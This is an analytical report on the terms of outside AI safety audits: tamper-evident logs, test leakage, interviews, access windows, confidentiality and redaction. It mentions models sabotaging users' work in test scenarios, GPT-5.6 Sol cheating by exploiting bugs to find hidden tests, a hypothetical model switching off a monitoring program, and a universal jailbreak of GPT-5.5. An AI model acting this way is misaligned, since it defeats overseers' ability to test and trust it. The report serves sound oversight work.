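Nobody touched entries 3 and 4, but their hashes have changed too. If the auditor wrote down 428 at the end of the day, anyone who recomputes the chain and gets 105 will know somebody has altered the log.

In the toy example, someone could easily change 30 to 1,030 without changing any of the hashes. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody has found a practical way to alter an entry without changing its SHA-256 hash.

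The auditor needs to keep a note of the last hash because someone who controls the whole log could change entry 2, recompute everything after it, and present a consistent chain that ends in 105. Another party can detect the change only if it has kept the original final hash, so the two sides should exchange the latest one at least daily. They could also publish it. From 1995, the company Surety printed a weekly hash of its customers' records in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where nobody could alter it.

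A matching hash chain proves that nobody has changed the log since the parties exchanged the hash, but the log may have been incomplete or inaccurate from the start. The hashes will still match if the software never recorded an action or recorded it under the wrong name. An auditor who photographs a screen, for example, creates no entry. The software can add an empty entry every minute so that switching off the recorder leaves a visible gap, but this helps only if the software itself can be trusted. Where the developer runs the log, the auditor should be able to inspect the logging software or keep a separate record.

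### How a log can spoil a test

The main objection to a complete log is that it lets the developer see the auditors' tests. Suppose auditors have written 500 unpublished scenarios in which a model could sabotage its user's work, and the model does so in 60 of them, or 12%. The developer finds all 500 in the log and trains its next model on them, and the new model passes every one. It might still sabotage the user's work in 12% of new scenarios, but an auditor who reuses the old set will report that the problem is gone.

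This can happen without any intention to cheat. A log in ordinary company storage might end up in the training data by accident, and a conscientious engineer who sees a failure will want to fix it. The developer needs to learn about failures, because fixing them is one purpose of an audit. A sensible compromise is for auditors to describe the fault, hand over a few examples, and withhold the remaining scenarios to test whether the fix worked.

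A log also reveals what the auditors suspect. If they open every file about one training run, the developer can prepare its explanation before they ask a question, or alter the files they haven't reached. Using AI agents makes this worse, because auditors often state their hypothesis in plain English in an agent's instructions, while their own searches would only hint at it. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

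Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing auditors' queries for patterns that suggest someone is trying to reconstruct the developer's methods. They make the developer alone responsible for this review, but both parties responsible for session logs and anomaly monitoring. Reviewing queries can reveal more about a test than most other controls, so auditors have a strong reason to want shared responsibility for it.

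### Keeping the log away from the people who train the model

The easiest remedy is to let security staff read the log but forbid them to share it with the teams that train the model. This should prevent most accidental leaks into training data. But outsiders can't see whether staff follow this rule, and both groups answer to the same executives. A security officer puzzled by an odd query will be tempted to ask a model engineer about it. Auditors would have more reason to trust the arrangement if the software recorded everyone who opened the log and sent the auditors that record.

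Alternatively, the log can contain only a hash of each query. If the developer later suspects a leak, the auditor produces the original queries and the developer checks them against the hashes. The auditor should add a long random string to each query before hashing it, or the developer could hash a list of likely questions and look for matches. This matters even more for documents, because the developer has copies of all of them and could easily work out which ones the auditor opened.

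However, hashing queries makes monitoring much less useful. If an auditor asked a model without refusals for help with a real cyberattack, the log would show only a meaningless string of characters. A developer has good reason to insist on readable queries when a model is both dangerous and unprotected, but much less reason when auditors are testing whether an ordinary model deceives its users.

A neutral custodian, such as a law firm or a government institute, could keep the auditors' queries in readable form without showing them to the developer. The software would encrypt each entry so that only the custodian could read it, and the custodian would open the log only on suspicion of a leak. The parties would have to define suspicion narrowly, or a developer could allege a leak whenever it wanted to see the queries. They might require some evidence, such as a rival's sudden use of a secret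 method, and let the custodian release only the entries about that method.

Neutral custody has its own drawbacks. A custodian that served several developers would be an attractive target because its logs would contain secrets from all of them. Logs also can't prevent a leak if nobody reads them until afterward. The custodian would therefore have to do the monitoring too, which requires staff who understand AI audits, and such people are already scarce.

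All these remedies protect the log, but unless the model runs in a secure enclave, the developer's servers also receive every prompt in readable form and may store it somewhere else. This matters in the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where staff of the nonprofit research lab will run some of their own tests on OpenAI's models using devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. In such an arrangement, a ban on storing or reusing prompts anywhere in the company is at least as important as the rules for the log.

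Auditors can also check whether a developer has trained on their questions. They could divide 500 questions at random into two halves, use one half now, and keep the other on their own computers until they test the next model on both. If that model passes 98% of the questions used earlier and 88% of those held back, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer would need to explain it. The check works only once per set of questions, because the developer will then have had a chance to see both halves.

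### Observers and frank conversations

Auditors learn from people as well as files, and supervision can change what people will tell them. The unnamed source who told Reuters in October 2026 about a possible ban on working at two developers at once also said the companies might have employees observe embedded teams as they worked. One anonymous source is weak evidence of what the companies will do.

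An engineer who thinks her team rushed a safety test may not say so in front of a colleague from the security department. This would be a serious loss to the audit. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR's proposed method for investigating incidents also includes employee interviews, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

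Some staff may already be nervous. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. He wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account, and he has a grievance against the company. An escort would do little to reduce the fear he describes, though that fear has nothing to do with escorts.

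A developer can supervise auditors' conversations with its employees without attending them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

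According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against false rumours, but a request for attestation also reveals to the company what somebody has said. If only four people knew about a failed test, the request narrows the possible sources to those four. Auditors can make the source harder to identify by finding the same fact in a document or waiting until several people have mentioned it.

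The parties could limit escorts to the tasks that need them. Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, a state may have representatives accompany inspectors, provided they don't delay or impede the inspection. An escort at an AI company could similarly watch for cameras and unauthorised copying but stay out of interviews and the auditors' own meetings.

Private interviews, which METR has asked for, would remove the observer, but interviewees might still be afraid to speak freely. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, United Nations weapons inspectors had the right to interview Iraqis without officials present. In January 2003, their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his team had invited about 11 people to interviews in Baghdad, and that all had insisted on either having an Iraqi official present or meeting at the government's monitoring directorate. He suggested that they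 might want evidence that they had said nothing unwelcome.

AI company employees face much milder consequences, but they may also worry that a private meeting will look like an accusation. Auditors can reduce this risk by making the meetings routine. If they see 30 people for half an hour each, some of them picked at random, the company can't easily tell which ones had something to report.

### A record of requests and refusals

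Auditors can use a log to prove what they requested, what the developer refused and what arrived late. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the Hugging Face attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Reuters reports that they had planned to spend two days there, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. A dated list of requests and deliveries would help readers judge how much of the work relied on incomplete data. It could also protect OpenAI from unfair suspicion if its staff had made an honest mistake and corrected it quickly.

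Transluce has promised something close to this. It says it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". An auditor's explanation is more convincing when it's backed by a record the developer can't dispute, so both sides should confirm each request and answer at the time and include them in the linked log.

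The dates of requests and deliveries can be as informative as the refusals. Suppose auditors ask on day 3 of a 20-day audit for 10,000 transcripts from one training run, and the developer delivers 4,000 on day 6 and the rest on day 19. The developer has refused nothing, but the auditors have less than two days to study the last 6,000.

The same log can discourage auditors from reporting results selectively. If they ran 50 versions of a test and reported only the three that produced alarming behaviour, the developer could point to the other 47. A later auditor could also use the record of code and settings to repeat the work.

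A record of auditors' requests shows only what they knew to ask for. An empty list of refusals may mean that the developer shared material freely, or that the auditors didn't know which documents existed. A developer could make the list more informative by giving auditors an index of its training runs, internal tests and incident reports on the first day.

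## Limits on how long access lasts

An auditor's access can run out when the credentials expire, when the agreed working days are over, or when the developer releases the model and the findings come too late to affect the release decision. Expiring credentials are a security safeguard. When an audit starts and how long it lasts depend mostly on the release schedule.

A developer could satisfy one limit and defeat the purpose of another. If it gave auditors 20 working days of access starting five working days before release, the public would be using the model for the last 15 working days. It could also start access two months before release but end it after three days.

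### Accounts that switch themselves off

The simplest safeguard is an account that expires on a set date, so nobody has to remember to close it. Charnock and colleagues list such accounts among the controls that other industries use. A system can also issue a key at each login that expires after, say, eight hours. If keys had expired daily, the attacker who used METR's stolen key for three weeks would have needed a new one every day. The attacker could have got new keys only during the several days when METR's faulty app was open.

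Short-lived keys can also disrupt an audit. A 14-hour test will fail if its key expires after eight hours. The server should therefore refuse new logins after the deadline but let running tests finish and save their results.

Access that lasts longer than it is needed is most dangerous when it lets someone change the model, because that person could go on altering it unnoticed. Hurel and colleagues say that access to computing infrastructure is the hardest to detect and revoke. They also warn that a backdoor in a tool connected to the model could give an attacker lasting access. Their real-world example is weaker support because it is closer to a file being exposed by mistake than to an account being left active. A contractor of Anthropic's left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

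After an auditor's main account expires, they may still have access through a shared folder, a chat channel, a key pasted into a script or a door badge. Hurel and colleagues therefore also recommend termination checklists and searches for dormant accounts. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, asks signatories to check at least every six months who may access unreleased weights. That is too infrequent to be the only safeguard for auditors, since someone whose audit ended just after a check could keep access for almost six months.

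### Returning and destroying data

Hurel and colleagues want contracts to require that data be destroyed, and want evaluators to have rules for storing test transcripts. METR's experience supports this, because the flaw in its public website could not have exposed sensitive data that METR had already deleted.

However, deletion is hard to prove, since copies can survive in backups, and it destroys the evidence for the auditor's findings. American rules, by contrast, require financial auditors to keep their audit papers for seven years. An AI auditor and a developer could compromise by leaving a sealed copy of the evidence with a neutral custodian, giving the auditor a hash of that copy, and destroying the rest.

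Developers also hold auditors' data, but the EU Code forbids them to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators an interface that retains no data. Google DeepMind and xAI neither log nor retain the tests, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible.

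### The 20-day standard and actual practice

The Code of Practice says that evaluation teams should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. As an example, it calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This wording is softer than a requirement, although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe it as one. The right length depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, so a company could defend ten days for a routine test, and an auditor could ask for 40 days for a new one.

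Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute reports that UK AISI got its early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Anthropic released the model on 29 September, five working days later. For three other companies, the institute gives the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release, based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

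| Model | Reported access before release | Rough working days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One week | 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One week or slightly less | 5 | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Two to three weeks at most | 10–15 | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks at most | 15–25 | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 | More than five weeks at most | Over 25 | Future of Life Institute |

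The table probably overstates how much time the last three companies gave evaluators, because some evaluators may have had much less time than the one with the most. xAI is the only company clearly above 20 days, but it didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't check its answer with them. Charnock and colleagues, who used public information, found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 days.

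Even the figure for GPT-5 is uncertain. METR says it received access four weeks before the release, which is longer than the institute's maximum. Both could be right if METR's access was interrupted or ended early. Reports could prevent this confusion by giving the start and end dates of access and the number of working days in between.

Published accounts of two OpenAI models from 2026 don't establish how much time auditors now get. METR (2026) lists what it received to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June, including the raw chain of thought and a version called "railfree", but doesn't say how long it had them. In April, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards on many different requests, for GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its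 own outside testers had confirmed this, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. Auditors therefore need time after a fix as well as before one. Some audits do last much longer than six hours, such as an eleven-week assessment by METR.

### What more time buys

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing prompts and public tests to find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Giving these evaluators more documents is of little use because they have no time to read them. Deeper access to the model, such as to its output probabilities, can partly make up for the lack of time.

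METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a test may need repair. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. But the model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs to discover a task's hidden tests. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these results robust. It doesn't attribute the problem to a lack of time, but closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would have taken longer.

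Longer access also lets auditors repeat tests more times. Suppose a model sabotages a long task in 1% of attempts, each attempt takes all night, and the auditor can run ten at once. After five nights and 50 attempts, there is still a 61% chance that the auditor has seen no sabotage. After 20 nights and 200 attempts, the chance falls to 13%. With more computing power, the auditor could run more attempts at once and need fewer nights. The EU Code accordingly asks developers to provide enough computing power for repeated and parallel runs.

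### A 20-day schedule cut to five

Suppose an auditor with white-box access wants to know whether a model recognises tests without saying so, and whether this changes its behaviour. The right-hand column shows what would probably remain of the audit if the developer allowed only five days of access.

| Days | Work in a 20-day audit | Work in a five-day audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Set up accounts and tools; confirm the model version | Day 1, in a hurry |
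| 3–5 | Write matching pairs of test prompts and ordinary prompts | Use an old set |
| 6–8 | Record activations and train classifiers | Days 2–3 |
| 9–11 | Look for errors, rewrite prompts and repeat | None |
| 12–14 | Steer the activations and measure changes in behaviour | None |
| 15–16 | Repeat the main tests with new prompts | None |
| 17–18 | Discuss other explanations with the developer's staff | Day 4 |
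| 19–20 | Write the report and pass export review | Day 5 |

Suppose that on day 8 a classifier separates tests from ordinary prompts with 90% accuracy. On day 9, the auditor notices that the test prompts are longer and rewrites them to match the ordinary ones. Accuracy falls to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An auditor whose access ended on day 8 would have reported the 90% and raised a false alarm, so longer access can protect the developer as well as the public.

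The short audit also omits the steering experiment, the only part of the schedule that tests whether recognition affects behaviour. Using four times as many auditors wouldn't solve this, because they can't correct the prompts until they have seen the first results. Preparing on a mock model before the five days begin would help more.

### The developer's staff and a changing model

Longer audits take up more of the developer's engineering time. If an engineer spends half of each day answering questions and fixing connections, a 20-day audit takes ten days of work. Five such audits would take 50 days, when the company needs its engineers to finish the model.

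The model may also change while auditors are testing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a version from 20 business days before release may differ too much from the one customers get. But waiting for the final version could delay the release by a month. Auditors could instead test a nearly finished version for 15 days, then spend the last five repeating the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers both early versions and final candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute.

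Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should come with explicit conditions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For example, a finding about a model's activations might lapse after further training, while one about the developer's rules for approving releases could remain valid. This would stop a developer from citing an old audit as evidence about a new model.

A developer can also gain time by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it began with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and would continue testing before the wider release. If outside auditors kept their access during such a preview, they would gain weeks of testing while few others could use the model.

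### An anomaly on the last day

Suppose an auditor's account closes at six o'clock on day 20. That afternoon, the model switches off a monitoring program in three of 40 runs, after never doing so in 200 earlier runs. The cause could be a bug in the test, a change to the model or a dangerous tendency, and the auditor needs about three days to find out which.

An automatic extension would give the auditor, say, five more working days. Developers sometimes allow extra time without one, as when the investigators' visits to OpenAI grew from two days to six, but an auditor can't rely on this. Without a prior agreement, the auditor would have to ask for a favour just when the developer has the most to lose. However, an auditor could abuse an unlimited right to extensions by reporting a new anomaly whenever access was about to end. The contract should therefore allow one extension, only to investigate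 an anomaly that the auditor has documented.

The contract should also say whether the release must wait, because extending an auditor's account does not by itself delay the release. The extra days are useful even if the developer releases the model, because the developer can still restrict it if the auditor confirms the danger.

Giving the auditor a right to say publicly that time ran out does not delay the developer. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion that begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access", which shows readers how limited the test was. Here, the auditor could report the three failures and say there was no time to find their cause. A company that wants to avoid that statement may offer another three days. If it doesn't, the public learns only that something may be wrong, which is unfair to the developer if the cause was a bug.

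Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that disputes should be settled through a fair process. The same principle could apply to the length of access. If a company refused three days of access without explanation, the refusal would count against it, unless it had a good reason, such as an urgent security problem on the servers.

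With standing access, the auditor's keys might last a week and renew automatically until both sides close the audit. An auditor who found an anomaly on Friday could then investigate it on Monday, and a forgotten key would expire within a week. However, the developer's staff would have to remain available, and the developer could end an awkward audit by letting the keys lapse. Renewal should therefore be the default, and the developer should have to give a written reason for refusing it.

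A short extension, combined with the right to report an unsolved problem, seems best for a single audit before a release. It would deal with most late surprises and give the developer a firm end date. Standing access makes more sense for auditors who will also examine the next model, because they can reuse their tools and knowledge.

### Expiry under continuous access

Brundage and colleagues want continuous access at their highest level of assurance. An auditor with such access could begin work before a model is finished, or even before employees start using it. That would improve on the outside safety tests of GPT-5, which ended after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. METR adds that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade the company's monitoring, a question that requires deep access to internal systems.

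An auditor with continuous access for a year can keep a general account open, but permission to read the records of a particular training run should end with the task that required it. The auditor will need different files from month to month. If they receive one new folder a week and nobody closes the old ones, a thief who steals the login at the end of the year can open 52 folders. The auditor should be able to renew permission quickly, since they may need a folder from March to investigate an anomaly in November.

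Auditors with continuous access still face the pressure of a release date. They will know the systems better and can finish much of the work early, but if the developer completes the final version on Monday and releases it on Friday, the auditors have only a few days to test it.

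## Duties of confidentiality and control over publication

A duty of confidentiality forbids auditors to pass on information they received on condition of secrecy, and it usually continues after their access ends. Developers often add terms that give them some control over what the auditor publishes.

### Who can punish a leak

Four sets of rules may apply to someone who learns a developer's secrets during an audit.

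| Rules | Who must obey them | Who enforces them | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever signed it | The developer, through a court or arbitrator | Court orders, compensation, loss of access |
| Trade-secret law | Anyone who knowingly takes, reveals or uses a secret improperly | The developer and public prosecutors | Court orders, compensation, fines, prison |
| Professional rules | Members of a licensed profession | Licensing bodies and regulators | Fines, loss of the licence |
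| Secrecy duties on officials | Government staff and some of the experts they appoint | The state | Dismissal, fines, prison |

Most audits begin with a contract. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) defines what information is confidential, what the auditor may use it for, and how long it must stay confidential. The terms of engagement cover the audit itself, including access, payment and the right to publish. NDAs usually make exceptions for information that is already public or that a court orders the auditor to reveal. An NDA binds only the parties to it, so an evaluation organisation that signs one also needs agreements with its own staff.

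Trade-secret law applies even to people who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement. US federal law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A developer that showed its methods to auditors without conditions could therefore lose legal protection for them. Deliberate theft is punishable by up to ten years in prison, but the law allows anyone to discover the same method independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully.

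Professional rules could in principle serve many of the same purposes. The code of the main American accountants' institute forbids members to disclose a client's confidential information without the client's specific consent, except in cases such as a valid subpoena. Accountants who audit public companies may also have to report illegal conduct to the board if it materially affects the accounts and management fails to correct it. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and if it doesn't, the auditors must do so. AI auditors have no licence that can be revoked and no comparable duty to report.

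The US Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal officials, including government testers, to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The penalties include dismissal and up to a year in prison. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that companies can't sue officials under this statute, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties would cover an expert whom the Commission appoints to examine a model, but it is less clear that they cover an evaluator whom a developer hires.

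Developers may also worry that journalists or rivals will use freedom-of-information law to get their documents from a government. The American law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, agencies have not had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. British law exempts information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence. Its exemption for commercial interests is weaker, because officials must weigh those interests against the public interest. These exemptions should protect most of what a developer would give a government tester, but officials and judges decide what they cover. Private organisations such as METR do not have to answer freedom-of-information requests.

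### What a court can repair

Suppose an auditor tells a rival about a training method that cost $300 million to develop. If the developer finds out quickly, a court can order the rival to stop using the method and pay compensation, which might repair most of the loss. In 2018, Uber settled a claim that it had stolen self-driving technology from Waymo, Google's sister company, by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promising not to use its confidential information. Waymo could point to about 14,000 files that an engineer had allegedly downloaded before he left, but an auditor who repeats one sentence from memory leaves no such evidence.

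If the auditor posts the method online instead, a court can do much less. Once the method is publicly known, it is no longer a trade secret, and rivals who had no part in the leak can generally use it. The developer could sue the auditor's organisation, but an organisation with $15 million could repay at most 5% of the loss.

Courts can do even less about stolen weights. A judge can order a website to remove them but cannot recall every copy. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing the files. If criminals used a stolen model in an attack, any compensation paid to the developer would not help the victims.

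Legal duties are therefore more useful for deterring leaks than for repairing the damage. They give auditors a strong reason to be careful, but they hardly deter an anonymous thief. The attackers who probed METR's systems in May 2026, for example, had made no promise of confidentiality. A contract can at least require the auditor to meet a security standard and to report any break-in promptly, so that the developer can change its passwords or fix an exposed weakness.

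A court might not be able to stop an auditor from going to work for a rival of the developer they audited. US federal trade-secret law does not let a judge block someone from taking a job merely because of what they know.

### Facts and conclusions

A developer has much better reasons to keep some parts of an audit report secret than others. Suppose a report contains these three sentences:

- The developer trained its monitor on 40,000 examples made with an unpublished method.
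- The monitor misses sabotage attempts that an AI agent splits between two files.
- The monitor is not good enough for this model.

The first sentence states a fact that could help a rival. The second could help an attacker, but only until the developer fixes the fault. The third gives the auditor's conclusion, which is of little use to either but would embarrass the company most.

NDAs can blur this distinction. If a contract defines confidential information to include anything derived from it, the third sentence may be confidential because the auditor based it on the first two. A contract between an AI company and an evaluation firm, seen by Reuters, can bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause protects facts if "confidential" is defined narrowly, but a broad definition gives the company something close to a veto over the findings.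 A fair contract would say that the auditor's conclusions, and a description of the access behind them, are never confidential in themselves.

Even then, the two can't be separated completely. Rivals learn where not to look from a conclusion such as "the improvement did not come from more computing power". And if a company leaves every conclusion in place but removes all the evidence, the conclusions become much easier to dismiss.

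### From a veto to a right to comment

Publication terms vary in what the developer may remove and in what the auditor may say about those removals. The table starts with the terms that give the developer the most control.

| Term | What the developer can do | What readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the whole report | Block the report or any sentence in it | Possibly nothing, not even that there was an audit |
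| Redaction of any unpublished information | Remove any fact that isn't already public | The conclusions and, if the contract allows, whether important evidence is missing |
| Redaction of listed categories | Remove only facts of agreed kinds, such as training methods | Everything outside the list |
| Redaction that the auditor may disclose and dispute | Remove facts, but face public criticism for it | Where the two sides disagree, but not the missing facts |
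| Comment only | Suggest changes, which the auditor may reject | Whatever the auditor publishes within the limits of the NDA |

For most deep audits, the best combination of these terms is probably a short list of categories that the developer may redact, with a right for the auditor to dispute each redaction. The list has to be specific, because a category such as "commercially sensitive information" could cover the whole report. "Details of how the company generates training data" is specific enough. A right to comment is enough when the auditor has seen few secrets, but it is risky for the developer in a deep audit, because the auditor may not realise that a harmless-looking number would help a competitor.

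A company with the power to block or redact a review may not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though they made small changes to the wording and improved a method after the company's comments. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal risk report, so it probably contained little that the company would want to dispute or withhold.

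That candour is welcome, but published reviews are poor evidence of how companies use a veto. If a developer commissioned ten reviews, blocked the two most critical and left the others alone, the eight published reviews could all truthfully state that the developer had removed nothing from them.

Where the developer can only redact, readers can learn a lot from a short statement by the auditor about the redactions. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato of METR listed what METR had left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of it had affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly says of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions.

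A company can also avoid redactions by leaving evidence out of the draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the company had not asked for comment on specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate. A statement about redactions should therefore also cover important evidence left out of the draft.

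Auditors could ask for contract terms modelled on California's frontier AI law, SB 53, although its redaction rule covers developers' own documents and not auditors' reports. When developers publish the safety documents the law requires, they may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

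### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

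Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators who had already worked with it controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

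These replies contradict the story less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting one, but still expected to remove whatever was confidential, and mentioned a right to disclose major redactions but not to dispute them. The account of the earlier demands depends on anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how strict the demands were or whether the companies would have insisted on them.

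Anthropic's reason for treating new firms differently is only partly convincing. A new firm is more likely to reveal a secret by mistake, but a right to redact would prevent that just as well. A right to approve publication also gives Anthropic power over the conclusions, and a firm hoping for its second contract is least able to object. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, whether or not anyone says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

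In a public letter in September, signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed later that month included independent evaluation but did not say how it should work, so the terms still had to be negotiated. In mid-October, Reuters reported, Anthropic settled on terms under which evaluators with the least access need approval to publish, while those with more access face redactions they can dispute.

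### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most revealing test of a redaction right so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, past efficiency gains, staff surveys and figures on the amount of code written. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic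 withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index of test scores that Anthropic uses, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Infobae reports that METR guessed the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called that number very uncertain.

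Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

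So readers can inspect the index figures but little of the evidence METR used to interpret them. This matters most for the forecast, in which METR saw no convincing sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop progress in the following 12 months. METR also said its view of such bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An outside economist or engineer would want to know what changed METR's mind, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

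### Anthropic's reasons and the objection to them

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drove the acceleration would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said it was still weighing the tradeoffs.

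The argument about a roadmap has merit. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing a list of ways to speed it up is a bad safety measure. However, the redactions also protected Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can judge how much of the missing evidence would have helped another developer. A chart of training techniques might have helped, but the results of a staff opinion poll probably wouldn't have.

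The headline finding, that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed, is also a weak test of whether the company would let an auditor publish something damaging. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and the finding was unlikely to put off many investors.

METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is a better test and was published under the same redaction terms. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and ETV Bharat quotes its finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

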